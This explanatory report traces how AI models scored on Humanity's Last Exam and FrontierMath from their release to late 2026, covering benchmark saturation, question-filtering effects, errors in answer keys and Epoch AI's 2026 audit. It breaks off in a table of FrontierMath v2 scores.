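# How AI models scored on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, from release to late 2026

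## What the 2025 AI Index reported and why harder tests were built

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FrontierMath are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. Their makers wanted questions that would stay hard, because models had nearly solved the older tests. The technical chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives early scores of 8.80% for the top system on HLE and 2% for AI systems on FrontierMath. By late 2026 the best models scored roughly 60 to 75% on HLE and about 90% on a corrected version of FrontierMath.

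The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built HLE from questions written by professors and other subject specialists. Its 2,500 questions cover more than a hundred subjects, and some include images. Each question has a single answer that a grader can check. The developers threw out any question that an existing model could answer.

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It consists of hundreds of original problems in fields such as number theory, real analysis and algebraic geometry, and a single problem may take a mathematician hours or days. The 2% was the best result among the models Epoch AI ran at release, though OpenAI had announced about 25% for its o3 model before the Index came out.

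### Saturation

Stanford HAI brought up the two tests because older ones were saturated, meaning that top models scored too high for the results to tell them apart. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is the usual example. One of the earliest models tested on it scored 27.9%. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 92.3%, above the human baseline of 89.8%. On GSM8K, a set of about 8,000 grade-school word problems, the best score was 97.72%, and several other models scored around 96%. Scores on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, rose from 6.9% on its release in 2021 to 97.9% in January 2025.

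SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real faults in public software projects, shows how quickly scores can rise. The best model solved 4.4% of the problems at the end of 2023, and o3 solved 71.7% about a year later. The test isn't saturated yet, but at that pace it probably will be within a few years.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest score that seems achievable. To measure how alike the scores are, the paper uses a saturation index of e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the gap's standard error, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce on a test of that size. The index is 1 when the top five models tie, 0.37 when the gap is one standard error, and 0.02 when it is two. Of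 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, which means that at most about 0.6 of a standard error separated first place from fifth.

That count depends heavily on how the analysis treats test size. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, so that a test of 10,000 questions is treated as if it had 100 and a few enormous tests don't dominate the analysis. When they used the real number of questions instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. The order from least to most saturated barely changed, though, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Their results are therefore more reliable for comparing how saturated tests are than for counting how many are saturated.

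### The case for harder tests

When models score near the top of a test, it becomes hard to rank them, because a real difference between two models shrinks to almost nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which scored about 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer choices per question.

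Progress is also hard to see when scores are close to 100%. The record on GSM8K is 97.72%, so a new model can beat it by at most 2.28 points, however much better it is. The possible gain may be even smaller, because mistakes in a benchmark can hold scores below 100%, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The last few points then measure agreement with a faulty answer key.

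Harder questions lower models' scores, which leaves room to measure improvement. The new scores are meaningful only if models have not seen the questions in training, so some or all of the questions are kept unpublished. Researchers at Scale AI had found that such exposure had affected many models' GSM8K results. Models must also be unable to gain points by guessing. On a test with four options per question, random guessing earns 25% on average, so the bottom quarter of the scale is wasted.

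The evidence that these features make a test last longer is thin. Akhtar and colleagues found less saturation among expert-written benchmarks than among others of similar age. They found no difference between public and private tests, but only four of their 60 were private, so this is very weak evidence either way. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than open-ended ones. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because of the formula, in which more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index. Apart from any effect on a test's lifespan, secrecy protects scores from inflation while the test is still in use.

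MMLU-Pro shows that a harder benchmark can stop separating the top models within roughly two years. It was released in 2024 as a harder replacement for MMLU. By early 2026, according to Stanford HAI, the leading 15 models all scored above 87% and were within about 4 points of each other.

Benchmark results can shape policy and influence what organisations buy, as Stanford HAI noted in 2025. If every developer quotes a score of more than 90 percent on a different old test, officials cannot tell how capable the models are or how quickly they are changing. A hard test that every developer uses would give policymakers a common reference point.

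*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced HLE, presents the benchmark as a measure of the gap between AI and human experts on closed-ended academic tasks, so HLE would be a fairly narrow reference point. Answering questions that have one checkable answer is very different from running a laboratory or maintaining a large piece of software, and an official who cares about those abilities will need other tests.

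### The trouble with scores near zero

One objection to harder tests is that a test every model fails is as useless for comparing models as one every model passes. As an extreme example, Ho and colleagues note that OpenAI's original GPT and its successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

The 2025 Index contains a less extreme case that I think is more damaging, because it involves models people were using at the time.

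On a 2024 qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a high-school competition, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and o1-preview scored 44.6%. Despite that gap, both scored 1% on FrontierMath, a research-grade test.

HLE was better at separating low-scoring models, largely because it has more questions. Stanford HAI's chart runs from 3.1% for GPT-4o to 8.8% for o1. With about 2,500 questions, the standard error on these scores is around half a point, so the 5.7-point gap is too large to be due to chance.

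Akhtar and colleagues reserve the word "stagnated" for a benchmark whose top models bunch together well below the ceiling. The usual reply is that better models can spread out again on such a test, as happened on MATH after its start at 6.9%, but not on a test already at its ceiling. This seems right, but it only helps if models take long enough to cross the middle of the scale for anyone to learn something from their progress. How long they take depends partly on the mix of questions.

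### A worked example

Suppose that every question on a test is equally hard. Give each model a number for its ability and the test a number for its difficulty, and let the share of correct answers be

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use this formula to calculate the chance of answering a single question correctly, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The table shows scores for a model whose ability rises in steps of 2. The last column is for a different test, in which a third of the questions are 4 units easier, a third are unchanged, and a third are 4 units harder.

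| Ability minus middle difficulty | Score, all questions equally hard | Score, three levels of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 17% |
| −2 | 12% | 33% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 67% |
| 4 | 98% | 83% |

This illustration uses no data from HLE or FrontierMath. On the test with equally hard questions, four equal gains in ability raise the score by 10, 38, 38 and 10 points. The curve is about fourteen times as steep at 50% as at 2%. Someone who saw only the scores would describe a slow start, a breakthrough and a plateau, although the model improved by the same amount each time.

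The curve is flatter when a test's questions vary in difficulty. On the mixed test, each step in ability adds 16 or 17 points, so the score rises almost in a straight line. Ho and colleagues apply their version of the formula to whole benchmarks. To account for the flattening, they multiply the difference between ability and difficulty by a slope that depends on how widely the question difficulties vary. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best models improved at a roughly steady rate, even though scores on individual benchmarks approached the maximum within years or months.

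Their method simplifies by reducing all of a model's abilities to one number. Claude models, for example, did better than it predicted on SWE-bench and worse on a test with images. The method also has trouble with new, hard tests. Nearly all the scores on such a test lie on the flat bottom of the curve, so a score of 2% is weak evidence of how far a model is from 50%. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of these tests as a result.

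Real benchmarks don't spread their questions evenly by difficulty. Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 benchmarks and found that many have gaps, which are ranges of difficulty with no questions. They prove that a model can improve within such a gap without any change in its score, no matter how often the test is repeated. In ten of the 25 benchmarks, spacing the questions evenly would require moving them by an average of at least a tenth of the full range of difficulty.

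### One year later

In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI reported that the best score on HLE had risen 30 percentage points in a year, from under 10% to 38.3%. In the chapter's first highlight, it concluded more broadly that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

That was premature for these two tests, because neither was saturated. The top score on HLE was 38.3%, and the best result at the time on FrontierMath's hardest set, Tier 4, was 31.3%. Later in the same chapter, Stanford HAI says more mildly that harder tests often stay useful for only a few years. Epoch AI hoped that FrontierMath would remain a challenge for years, but HLE's developers had speculated from the start that models could pass 50% by the end of 2025.

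The score still rose strikingly fast. On the curve for equally hard questions, going from 8.8% to 38.3% takes about 1.9 units of ability, a little less than one step in the table. Another 1.9 units would bring the score to 80%.

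## Humanity's Last Exam

HLE's first scores were low partly because its developers kept only questions that leading models of 2024 got wrong. That rule also let through questions with incorrect official answers, which limits how high any model can score.

### Collecting the questions

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for questions: $5,000 for each of the 50 best and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a co-author of the paper. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. Each question had to be original and have a short answer that specialists would accept and a quick web search would not find.

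One sample question is about a pair of small oval bones that hummingbirds have in the tissue where a tail muscle attaches. It asks how many paired tendons such a bone supports. Other questions need long reasoning more than rare knowledge, especially those in mathematics, which makes up 41% of the test.

About three quarters of the questions ask for an exact answer, such as a number or a short phrase. The other 24% are multiple choice, with at least five options each. About 14% of all questions include an image.

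Marking is automatic. The model being tested writes an explanation, a final answer and a confidence level from 0 to 100%, and a second model compares the final answer with the answer key. The second model accepts equivalent forms, such as a fraction in place of a decimal, and small numerical differences, but it is told not to solve the problem itself. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer gets no credit.

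### The model filter

Contributors had to test each question on several models before submitting it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the final version of the HLE paper, published in *Nature*, lists GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 for questions with images, and those four plus o1-mini and o1-preview for text-only questions. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

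Elsewhere, the paper describes the multiple-choice rule differently, as requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing. The two rules agree for a text-only question with five options, because one correct answer from six models is 17% and guessing would give 20%. They conflict for a five-option question with an image, because one correct answer from four models is 25%.

The developers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed to answer about 13,000 questions correctly. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped contributors improve these questions and narrowed them down to about 6,000 candidates. After a second round of review, 3,000 questions went into the first public release in January 2025. In April the developers finalized the set at 2,500, after removing questions with errors reported by the public and questions that were easy to look up, and adding some replacements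 from a reserve pool.

A simple example shows how much a filter like this can lower scores. Suppose a model answers half of the submitted questions correctly 10% of the time and the other half 60% of the time. Its score on the whole pool is 35%. Now keep only the questions that survive six independent failed attempts by models of the same ability:

- A harder question survives with probability 0.9^6, or about 53%.
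- An easier question survives with probability 0.4^6, or about 0.4%.

More than 99% of the surviving questions are therefore harder ones, and the model's expected score falls to 10.4%, although its ability has not changed. If the model improves enough to answer 20% of the harder questions and 80% of the easier ones correctly, its score rises from 35% to 50% on the original pool and roughly doubles, to 20.5%, on the filtered test.

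Real attempts aren't independent, because models tend to make similar mistakes and a model often repeats its own. o1 failed every exact-answer question when the questions were submitted, so it would have scored zero on them if it had always given the same answers. The developers attribute the nonzero scores to randomness in the models' answers and warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress."

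### First scores

The *Nature* version gives these results for models available when HLE came out, with DeepSeek-R1 tested only on questions without images.

| Model | Calibration error | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 8.5% (± 1.2) |
| o1 | 83 | 8.0% (± 1.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88 | 4.6% (± 0.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 4.1% (± 0.8) |
| GPT-4o | 89 | 2.7% (± 0.6) |

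GPT-4o scored lower than a random guesser might have. With five options per question, guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would earn 4.8% of the total marks. A score below that would be expected if the filter favoured questions with wrong options that the models used in it tended to choose. But the questions were also hard for DeepSeek-R1, which was not part of the filter and scored about the same as o1.

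Sources disagree about o1's score because the test changed. The first version of *Humanity's Last Exam* reports 9.1% on 3,000 questions graded by GPT-4o. The 8.0% score is for the final 2,500 questions, graded by o3-mini. The 8.8% in the 2025 AI Index probably comes from a version in between, since the public set had 2,700 questions at one point. These differences are small given the 1.1-point margin of error on o1's final score.

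Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. HLE's developers calculate it as a root-mean-square average, which gives large gaps extra weight. o1 had an accuracy of 8% and a calibration error of 83, so its stated confidence was typically around 90%. Users could not have relied on these models' stated confidence to identify wrong answers.

### Later scores

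Days after HLE came out, OpenAI released o3-mini, which scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, according to a later version of *Humanity's Last Exam*. The table below tracks scores without tools (no web search or running code). The April 2025 figure is the top score on Scale AI's leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). The early 2026 figure comes from *HLE-Verified*, in which Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each model five times per question and averaged the results.

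| Date | Model | Score without tools | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | All |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini | 13.4% | Text only |
| April 2025 | Leaderboard's top model | 18.6% | Text only |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | All |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | Text only |

Some of these scores are text-only and others cover the full exam, which makes them slightly less comparable, but this difference is far too small to explain the rise. The 38.3% in the 2026 AI Index fits the trend.

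In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web and spends up to 30 minutes on a task, had scored 26.6%, slightly more than GPT-5 scored without tools six months later. However, deep research took the test before the test's developers had removed the questions that were easy to look up. Fortune described the result as a nearly threefold increase over earlier leaders, which had scored roughly 9%. As the filter example shows, multiples like this can make progress look larger than it would on an unfiltered test.

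The *Nature* version groups the answers of six reasoning models by length. Accuracy rose with each doubling of length up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), then fell. Models may write the most on the questions they find hardest, so the fall doesn't prove that extra reasoning lowered accuracy.

Calibration also improved, though unevenly. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues found in April 2025 that the two models had much lower calibration errors than their predecessors. GPT-5's error was 50, so with an accuracy of 25%, its average stated confidence was at most about 75%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 21.6% and an error of 72, only slightly lower than DeepSeek-R1's.

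Without tools, models seem to have fallen short of the 50% that HLE's developers had thought plausible by the end of 2025. Of the models released in 2025 that Zhai and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 40.4%, and GPT-5.2 scored 33.4%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 48.2% on a corrected version of the questions, so most of the shortfall came from faults in the test.

Scores passed 50% in 2026. Artificial Analysis, which runs benchmarks itself, measured 61.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November, websites that collect scores from elsewhere listed another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 74.2%. The 61.4% figure is safer to use for now, because such websites often repeat developers' own figures, which can include runs with tools. The 12.8-point difference may therefore reflect test conditions as well as ability.

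### Errors in the answer key

A filter that rejects every question a model can answer also favors questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 logged attempts had a wrong answer key, and that no model gave the same wrong answer. All 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. Careful review could remove most of them, but HLE's reviewers did not have to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

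In 2025, FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that published research directly contradicted the answers to 29 ± 3.7% of them. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse used both human reviewers and AI analysis, and then released a smaller set of vetted questions.

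FutureHouse criticised a question that asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, may not behave like a noble gas, and does not appear in published estimates of what the Earth contains. It argued that the incentive to stump models had produced trick questions that confused even their writers.

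The developers' own estimate was lower, with a final expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. They recruited students from top US universities to solve 200 questions in full, and any disputes went back and forth among the students, question writers and organisers until they agreed. The developers then removed or revised questions with similar problems and repeated the exercise on another 200. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about 5 points either way.

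In response to FutureHouse, "Humanity's Last Exam" also reports a review of a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, which found disagreement on about 18%. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when one dissenting expert was enough to count against a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must dissent for an answer to be rejected.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* gives reasons for using several reviewers. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. Some answers also come from contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search might miss. If outsiders can't check these answers, though, they can't tell whether a model that disagrees is wrong.

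Zhai and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, including on its Qwen models, reviewed all 2,500 questions. They judged 668 sound as written and repaired 1,143. They marked the remaining 689 as uncertain, often because the experts disagreed or the question relied on unstated assumptions. Uncertain questions were especially common in physics, engineering and the humanities.

More than 668 questions had correct answers, because many of the repairs were only to formatting or to the written solution, which does not affect scores. Other repairs changed the answer. One question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both. The official answer was less than 1, because of tiny numerical differences in how chips do the calculations. The team corrected it to exactly 1, the theoretical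 rate.

On the corrected test, scores rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points, though the paper's summary gives 7 to 10. GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, its score rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Some of the apparent overconfidence therefore came from correct answers that the original key marked wrong.

The corrections left the seven models with published results in the same order, except that they broke one tie. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9. The size of the gains is less certain than the ranking, because the team used AI models to help check answers and suggest repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but using AI models could still have biased the new answer key towards answers that models tend to give.

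### The highest attainable score

If the developers' 15.4% expert disagreement rate came entirely from wrong answer keys, the maximum score for any model would be about 85%. The maximum could be somewhat higher, since an answer can be right even when experts disagree about it.

The Alibaba results point to a lower ceiling. Most models' gain on the whole test was about 26% of their gain on the questions whose wording or answer changed. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the text-only test. Models had matched the original key on 8 to 20% of them. A model that matched it at the same rate on those questions and got every other question right would score 76 to 79%. The ceiling would be even lower if some of the uncertain questions also have wrong keys.

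The ceiling for HLE scores is therefore probably between the mid-70s and the mid-80s. The 74.2% listed for Claude Fable 5.2 is near the bottom of that range, so small gains beyond it would be weak evidence of greater ability. A score well above 85% could mean that a model has learned the mistakes in the answer key. FrontierMath had a similar problem with errors, which led Epoch AI to release a corrected version.

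### Public questions and private checks

Models can learn the answer key because all 2,500 questions and answers are public, and AI developers can train on them deliberately or by accident. The *Nature* version therefore lists models released after HLE separately. HLE's makers also keep a private set of questions for comparison. A model that did much better on the public questions than on the private ones would probably have seen the public ones in training. But as of August 2025, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard gave no scores on the private set, so outsiders couldn't make the comparison.

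A model that repeats a wrong official answer may have memorised it, so these answers could provide another check for memorisation. On the changed questions, models matched 8 to 20% of the original answers, but this doesn't show whether they had memorised them, because some of those answers were correct and only needed reformatting. A useful test would count only questions whose official answer was clearly false and hard to reach by an ordinary mistake.

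Models with web search may also find answers online. Before settling on the final set, the developers checked by hand the questions that models answered correctly with search but incorrectly without it, and removed those that were easy to look up. Scores on the final set were similar to earlier ones, so the easily searched questions had done little to raise the scores of models without tools. The check can't protect against copies of HLE that people post online later, so scores with tools are harder to trust unless the tester blocks those pages.

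The developers have planned a successor called HLE-Rolling, with regular corrections and new questions, for when models score as high as the current exam allows. New questions would reduce the risk of memorised answers. But scores from different dates would come from different tests, and if new questions had to stump the newest models, a better model could score lower than an older one did on an earlier edition.

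## FrontierMath

Models' first scores on FrontierMath were even lower than on HLE. The benchmark's difficulty came from the mathematicians who wrote its problems. In 2026, Epoch AI used AI to recheck the problems and found errors in 42% of them. Models score much higher on the corrected version (v2) than they did on the original (v1).

### Writing the problems

More than 60 mathematicians worked on the first set of problems, according to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024). Every problem had to be new and unpublished, with an answer that a program could check, such as an exact whole number, a matrix or a formula. The answers are so large or complicated that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

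Under the settings in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can repeatedly reason, write and run Python, and read the output, using up to one million tokens per problem. It must answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. It submits a short Python function that returns the result, and it gets one point or none, regardless of its reasoning.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1-3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The v1 benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1-3 and 50 in Tier 4, which Epoch AI added in 2025. Twelve of the 350 problems were public.

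The number theorist Ken Ono wrote one of the public Tier 4 problems, which Yang-Hui He gives in full in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). The solver first has to find the smallest prime that meets four conditions. One is that the prime's class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails in a related number system, must itself be a prime of at least 5. Another is that a particular elliptic curve has only four rational points. The answer to this first step is 227, which has a class number of 5.

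The problem then defines two infinite expressions, F and G, and the solver must find the limit of F − G + F/G − G/F as the variable approaches 227/20. F and G both grow without bound there, but the combination approaches a finite value. An expert who knows the right theorem can replace the limit with a short finite sum. The value is a root of a polynomial, and the last step turns that polynomial into a whole number of about seventy digits. Yang-Hui He says most mathematicians outside the field could not even understand the question.

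Besiroglu and colleagues describe peer review for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, but they mention no rule for discarding problems that a model had solved. If there was no such rule, problem selection can't explain FrontierMath's low scores at release, though it partly explains HLE's. It also wouldn't have put the models that Epoch AI tested first at a disadvantage compared with later ones.

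### First scores

In November 2024, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. None solved more than 2% of the problems, even though they had plenty of time and could run Python.

Two winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some of the problems before the release. Terence Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought the only way to solve them in the near term, without a real expert in the area, would be for a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, to work with modern AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers said the ones he saw "looked like things I had no idea how to solve" and seemed to be at a different level from Olympiad problems.

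Yang-Hui He, who later helped write Tier 4, recalls a feeling at the launch that the test would stay hard for models for years and that they would not score above 5%. Within months they were scoring between 10% and 25%. The mix of problems may partly explain the surprise. Tao and Gowers had commented on research-level problems, but the set also included much easier ones, so a model could score above 5% without solving any problems like those they saw.

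### The dispute over o3

In December 2024, about six weeks after FrontierMath's release, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. Similarly, o3-mini scored 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch AI's.

Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference: OpenAI may have used better software around the model, let it compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. The November 2024 set had 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later set with 290.

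The change in problems can't account for the whole gap. If o3-mini solved 32% of 180 problems, it solved about 58. Even if it failed every problem Epoch AI added later, it would have scored 20% on the full 290. Subtracting ten solved problems, in case they were among those Epoch AI made public, still leaves 17%, well above the measured 11%.

Computing time and tools probably mattered more. OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each included two scores, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more, so the way OpenAI ran a model could change its score greatly. Epoch AI's figure is the better guide to what ordinary users got from o3, since OpenAI's higher figure is an estimate of what the company could achieve with far more resources.

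The result also drew attention to who had paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and solutions, except 50 solutions that Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

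Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known any of this. Epoch AI said it had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly, and had received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. But the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and it admitted that it should have been more open with them. According to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Outsiders would find a verbal promise hard to check, and OpenAI could also have gained an advantage without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose between versions of a model.

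The withheld solutions allow a direct test. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI could and could not see:

| | Solutions OpenAI could see | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1-3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The model scored higher on problems with visible solutions in Tiers 1-3 and on those with withheld solutions in Tier 4, but Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. This is reassuring but weak evidence. Because solutions were withheld for only 53 problems in Tiers 1-3, the 10-point difference there has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the data can't rule out an advantage of 20 points. The data also come from a 2026 model, so they don't settle whether access helped o3.

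### Scores on v1

Epoch AI began work on Tier 4 once models were making progress on the easier tiers. In May 2025 it flew about thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write problems. One of them, Yang-Hui He, recalls that models' scores at this level were indistinguishable from zero that spring.

All the scores in this table are for v1, and the first row is for an early version of the problem set.

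| Date | System | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | – |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | – |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | – | 2% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25% | – |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | – | 48% |

Some of these figures are a little low for technical reasons. Grok 4, for example, had network errors or timeouts on eight of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and Epoch AI generally marked these as wrong. In November 2025, Epoch AI also raised the token limit tenfold because models kept reaching it. In an earlier trial of the larger limit, GPT-5 had scored 29%, compared with 25% under the old limit.

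The last row is the least comparable with the others. AI co-mathematician is a Google DeepMind system in which many AI agents divide up a problem, search the literature, write code and review each other's work. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on, scored 19% in the standard set-up. Epoch AI entered the problems itself, so the developers never saw them. But the system had no limit on tokens or model calls, and probably cost more to run than anything else in the table. It solved five more problems than GPT-5.4 Pro, and some of that lead may be due to the extra computing.

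A single run understates how many problems a model can solve. Greg Burnham's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on Tiers 1-3. The model solved 29% of the problems in an average run and 46% at least once. The gains shrank as runs were added, from 5.4 percentage points between one run and two to 1.5 between 16 and 32. Across all the runs Epoch AI had on file, models had together solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%.

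Burnham estimated that these models would score below 70% even with unlimited attempts. He allowed for errors in up to 10% of the problems and concluded that about 20% were too hard for the models of the time. The audit has since found errors in far more than 10% of the problems, which makes his 20% estimate doubtful.

A 2025 competition at MIT provides a rough human comparison. Its teams, with about 40 strong undergraduates and experts in all, averaged 19% on 23 problems from Tiers 1-3 and together solved 35%, according to Digital Applied. If some of those problems had errors, the teams too would have lost marks for correct answers.

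### The 2026 audit

At release, Epoch AI thought that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. Its estimate came from second reviews of a random sample. In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people were checking the results. The corrected version came out on 12 June:

| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in v2 |
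|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1-3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

That makes 147 faulty problems out of 350. HLE's model filter let through questions with wrong answer keys, but FrontierMath's faults more likely came from the writing and reviewing. A problem that takes an expert several days to solve takes a reviewer nearly as long to check properly. While models failed almost every problem, their disagreement with the answer key was also very weak evidence of an error, and it became useful to Epoch AI only once they were usually right.

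Epoch AI had already found a few such cases. One of its public problems was worded incorrectly, and several models had given answers that were right for the question as written but didn't match the key. In January 2026 it found a fault in the marking program for one Tier 4 problem and raised the scores of GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, which had answered correctly. On a set of 48 problems, each is worth about 2 percentage points.

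Errors like these limit the scores models can reach. In Tiers 1-3, 172 of the 300 problems needed no change, so a model that solved all of those and got no credit for the rest would score 57%. The same calculation gives 62% for Tier 4. A model that solved 87% of the sound problems in Tiers 1-3 would score only 50% on v1, the same score as GPT-5.4 Pro. The errors also shrink the differences between models, so a 10-point lead on sound problems becomes a lead of about 6.

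The real ceiling was probably somewhat higher, because a model can sometimes match the answer key on a faulty problem, for example by guessing what the problem's author meant. By October 2025, models had solved 57% of Tiers 1-3 at least once, which equals the share of problems that needed no change. They are unlikely to have solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones, so some of the match must be coincidence. Even so, many of the problems that seemed too hard for them were probably just faulty.

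The errors do little to explain the low scores at release. If 42% of the problems were impossible to get right, a model that scored 2% would have scored at most about 3.5% on the rest.

### From v1 to v2

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), all scores were higher on v2, and models ranked in a similar order. Digital Applied collected figures for two systems on both versions of Tier 4, partly from other websites. AI co-mathematician scored 48% on the original version and 75.6% on v2, while GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% and 72.5%. AI co-mathematician stayed ahead, but its lead fell from about 13 points to 3.

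The audit could account for all of AI co-mathematician's gain. The system solved 23 problems on v1, which would be 56% of the 41 private problems left after Epoch AI removed seven. If it also solved eight of the twelve corrected problems, its total would rise to 31, or 75.6%.

GPT-5.5's gain is harder to explain this way. Its score rose from 17 problems to 29 or 30, so it would have had to solve all twelve corrected problems and lose none of the others. Some of the gain probably came from chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs of Tier 4, but not the same six.

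A change in the standard settings is a less likely cause, because Epoch AI's instructions for v2 specify the same token limits, time limits and Python tools as those for the final version of v1. Comparisons with scores from before November 2025 are less reliable, because those runs used a tenth of the token budget as well as a faulty test.

### Scores on v2

When v2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1-3 and 88% on Tier 4. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on Tier 4, with all models run at maximum effort on Epoch AI's standard set-up. Digital Applied's figure of 72.5% is within the margin of error, which is about 7 points for a set this small.

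OpenAI's next major model did better still. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these scores on Tier 4:

| Model | Score on Tier 4, v2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | 87.8% |
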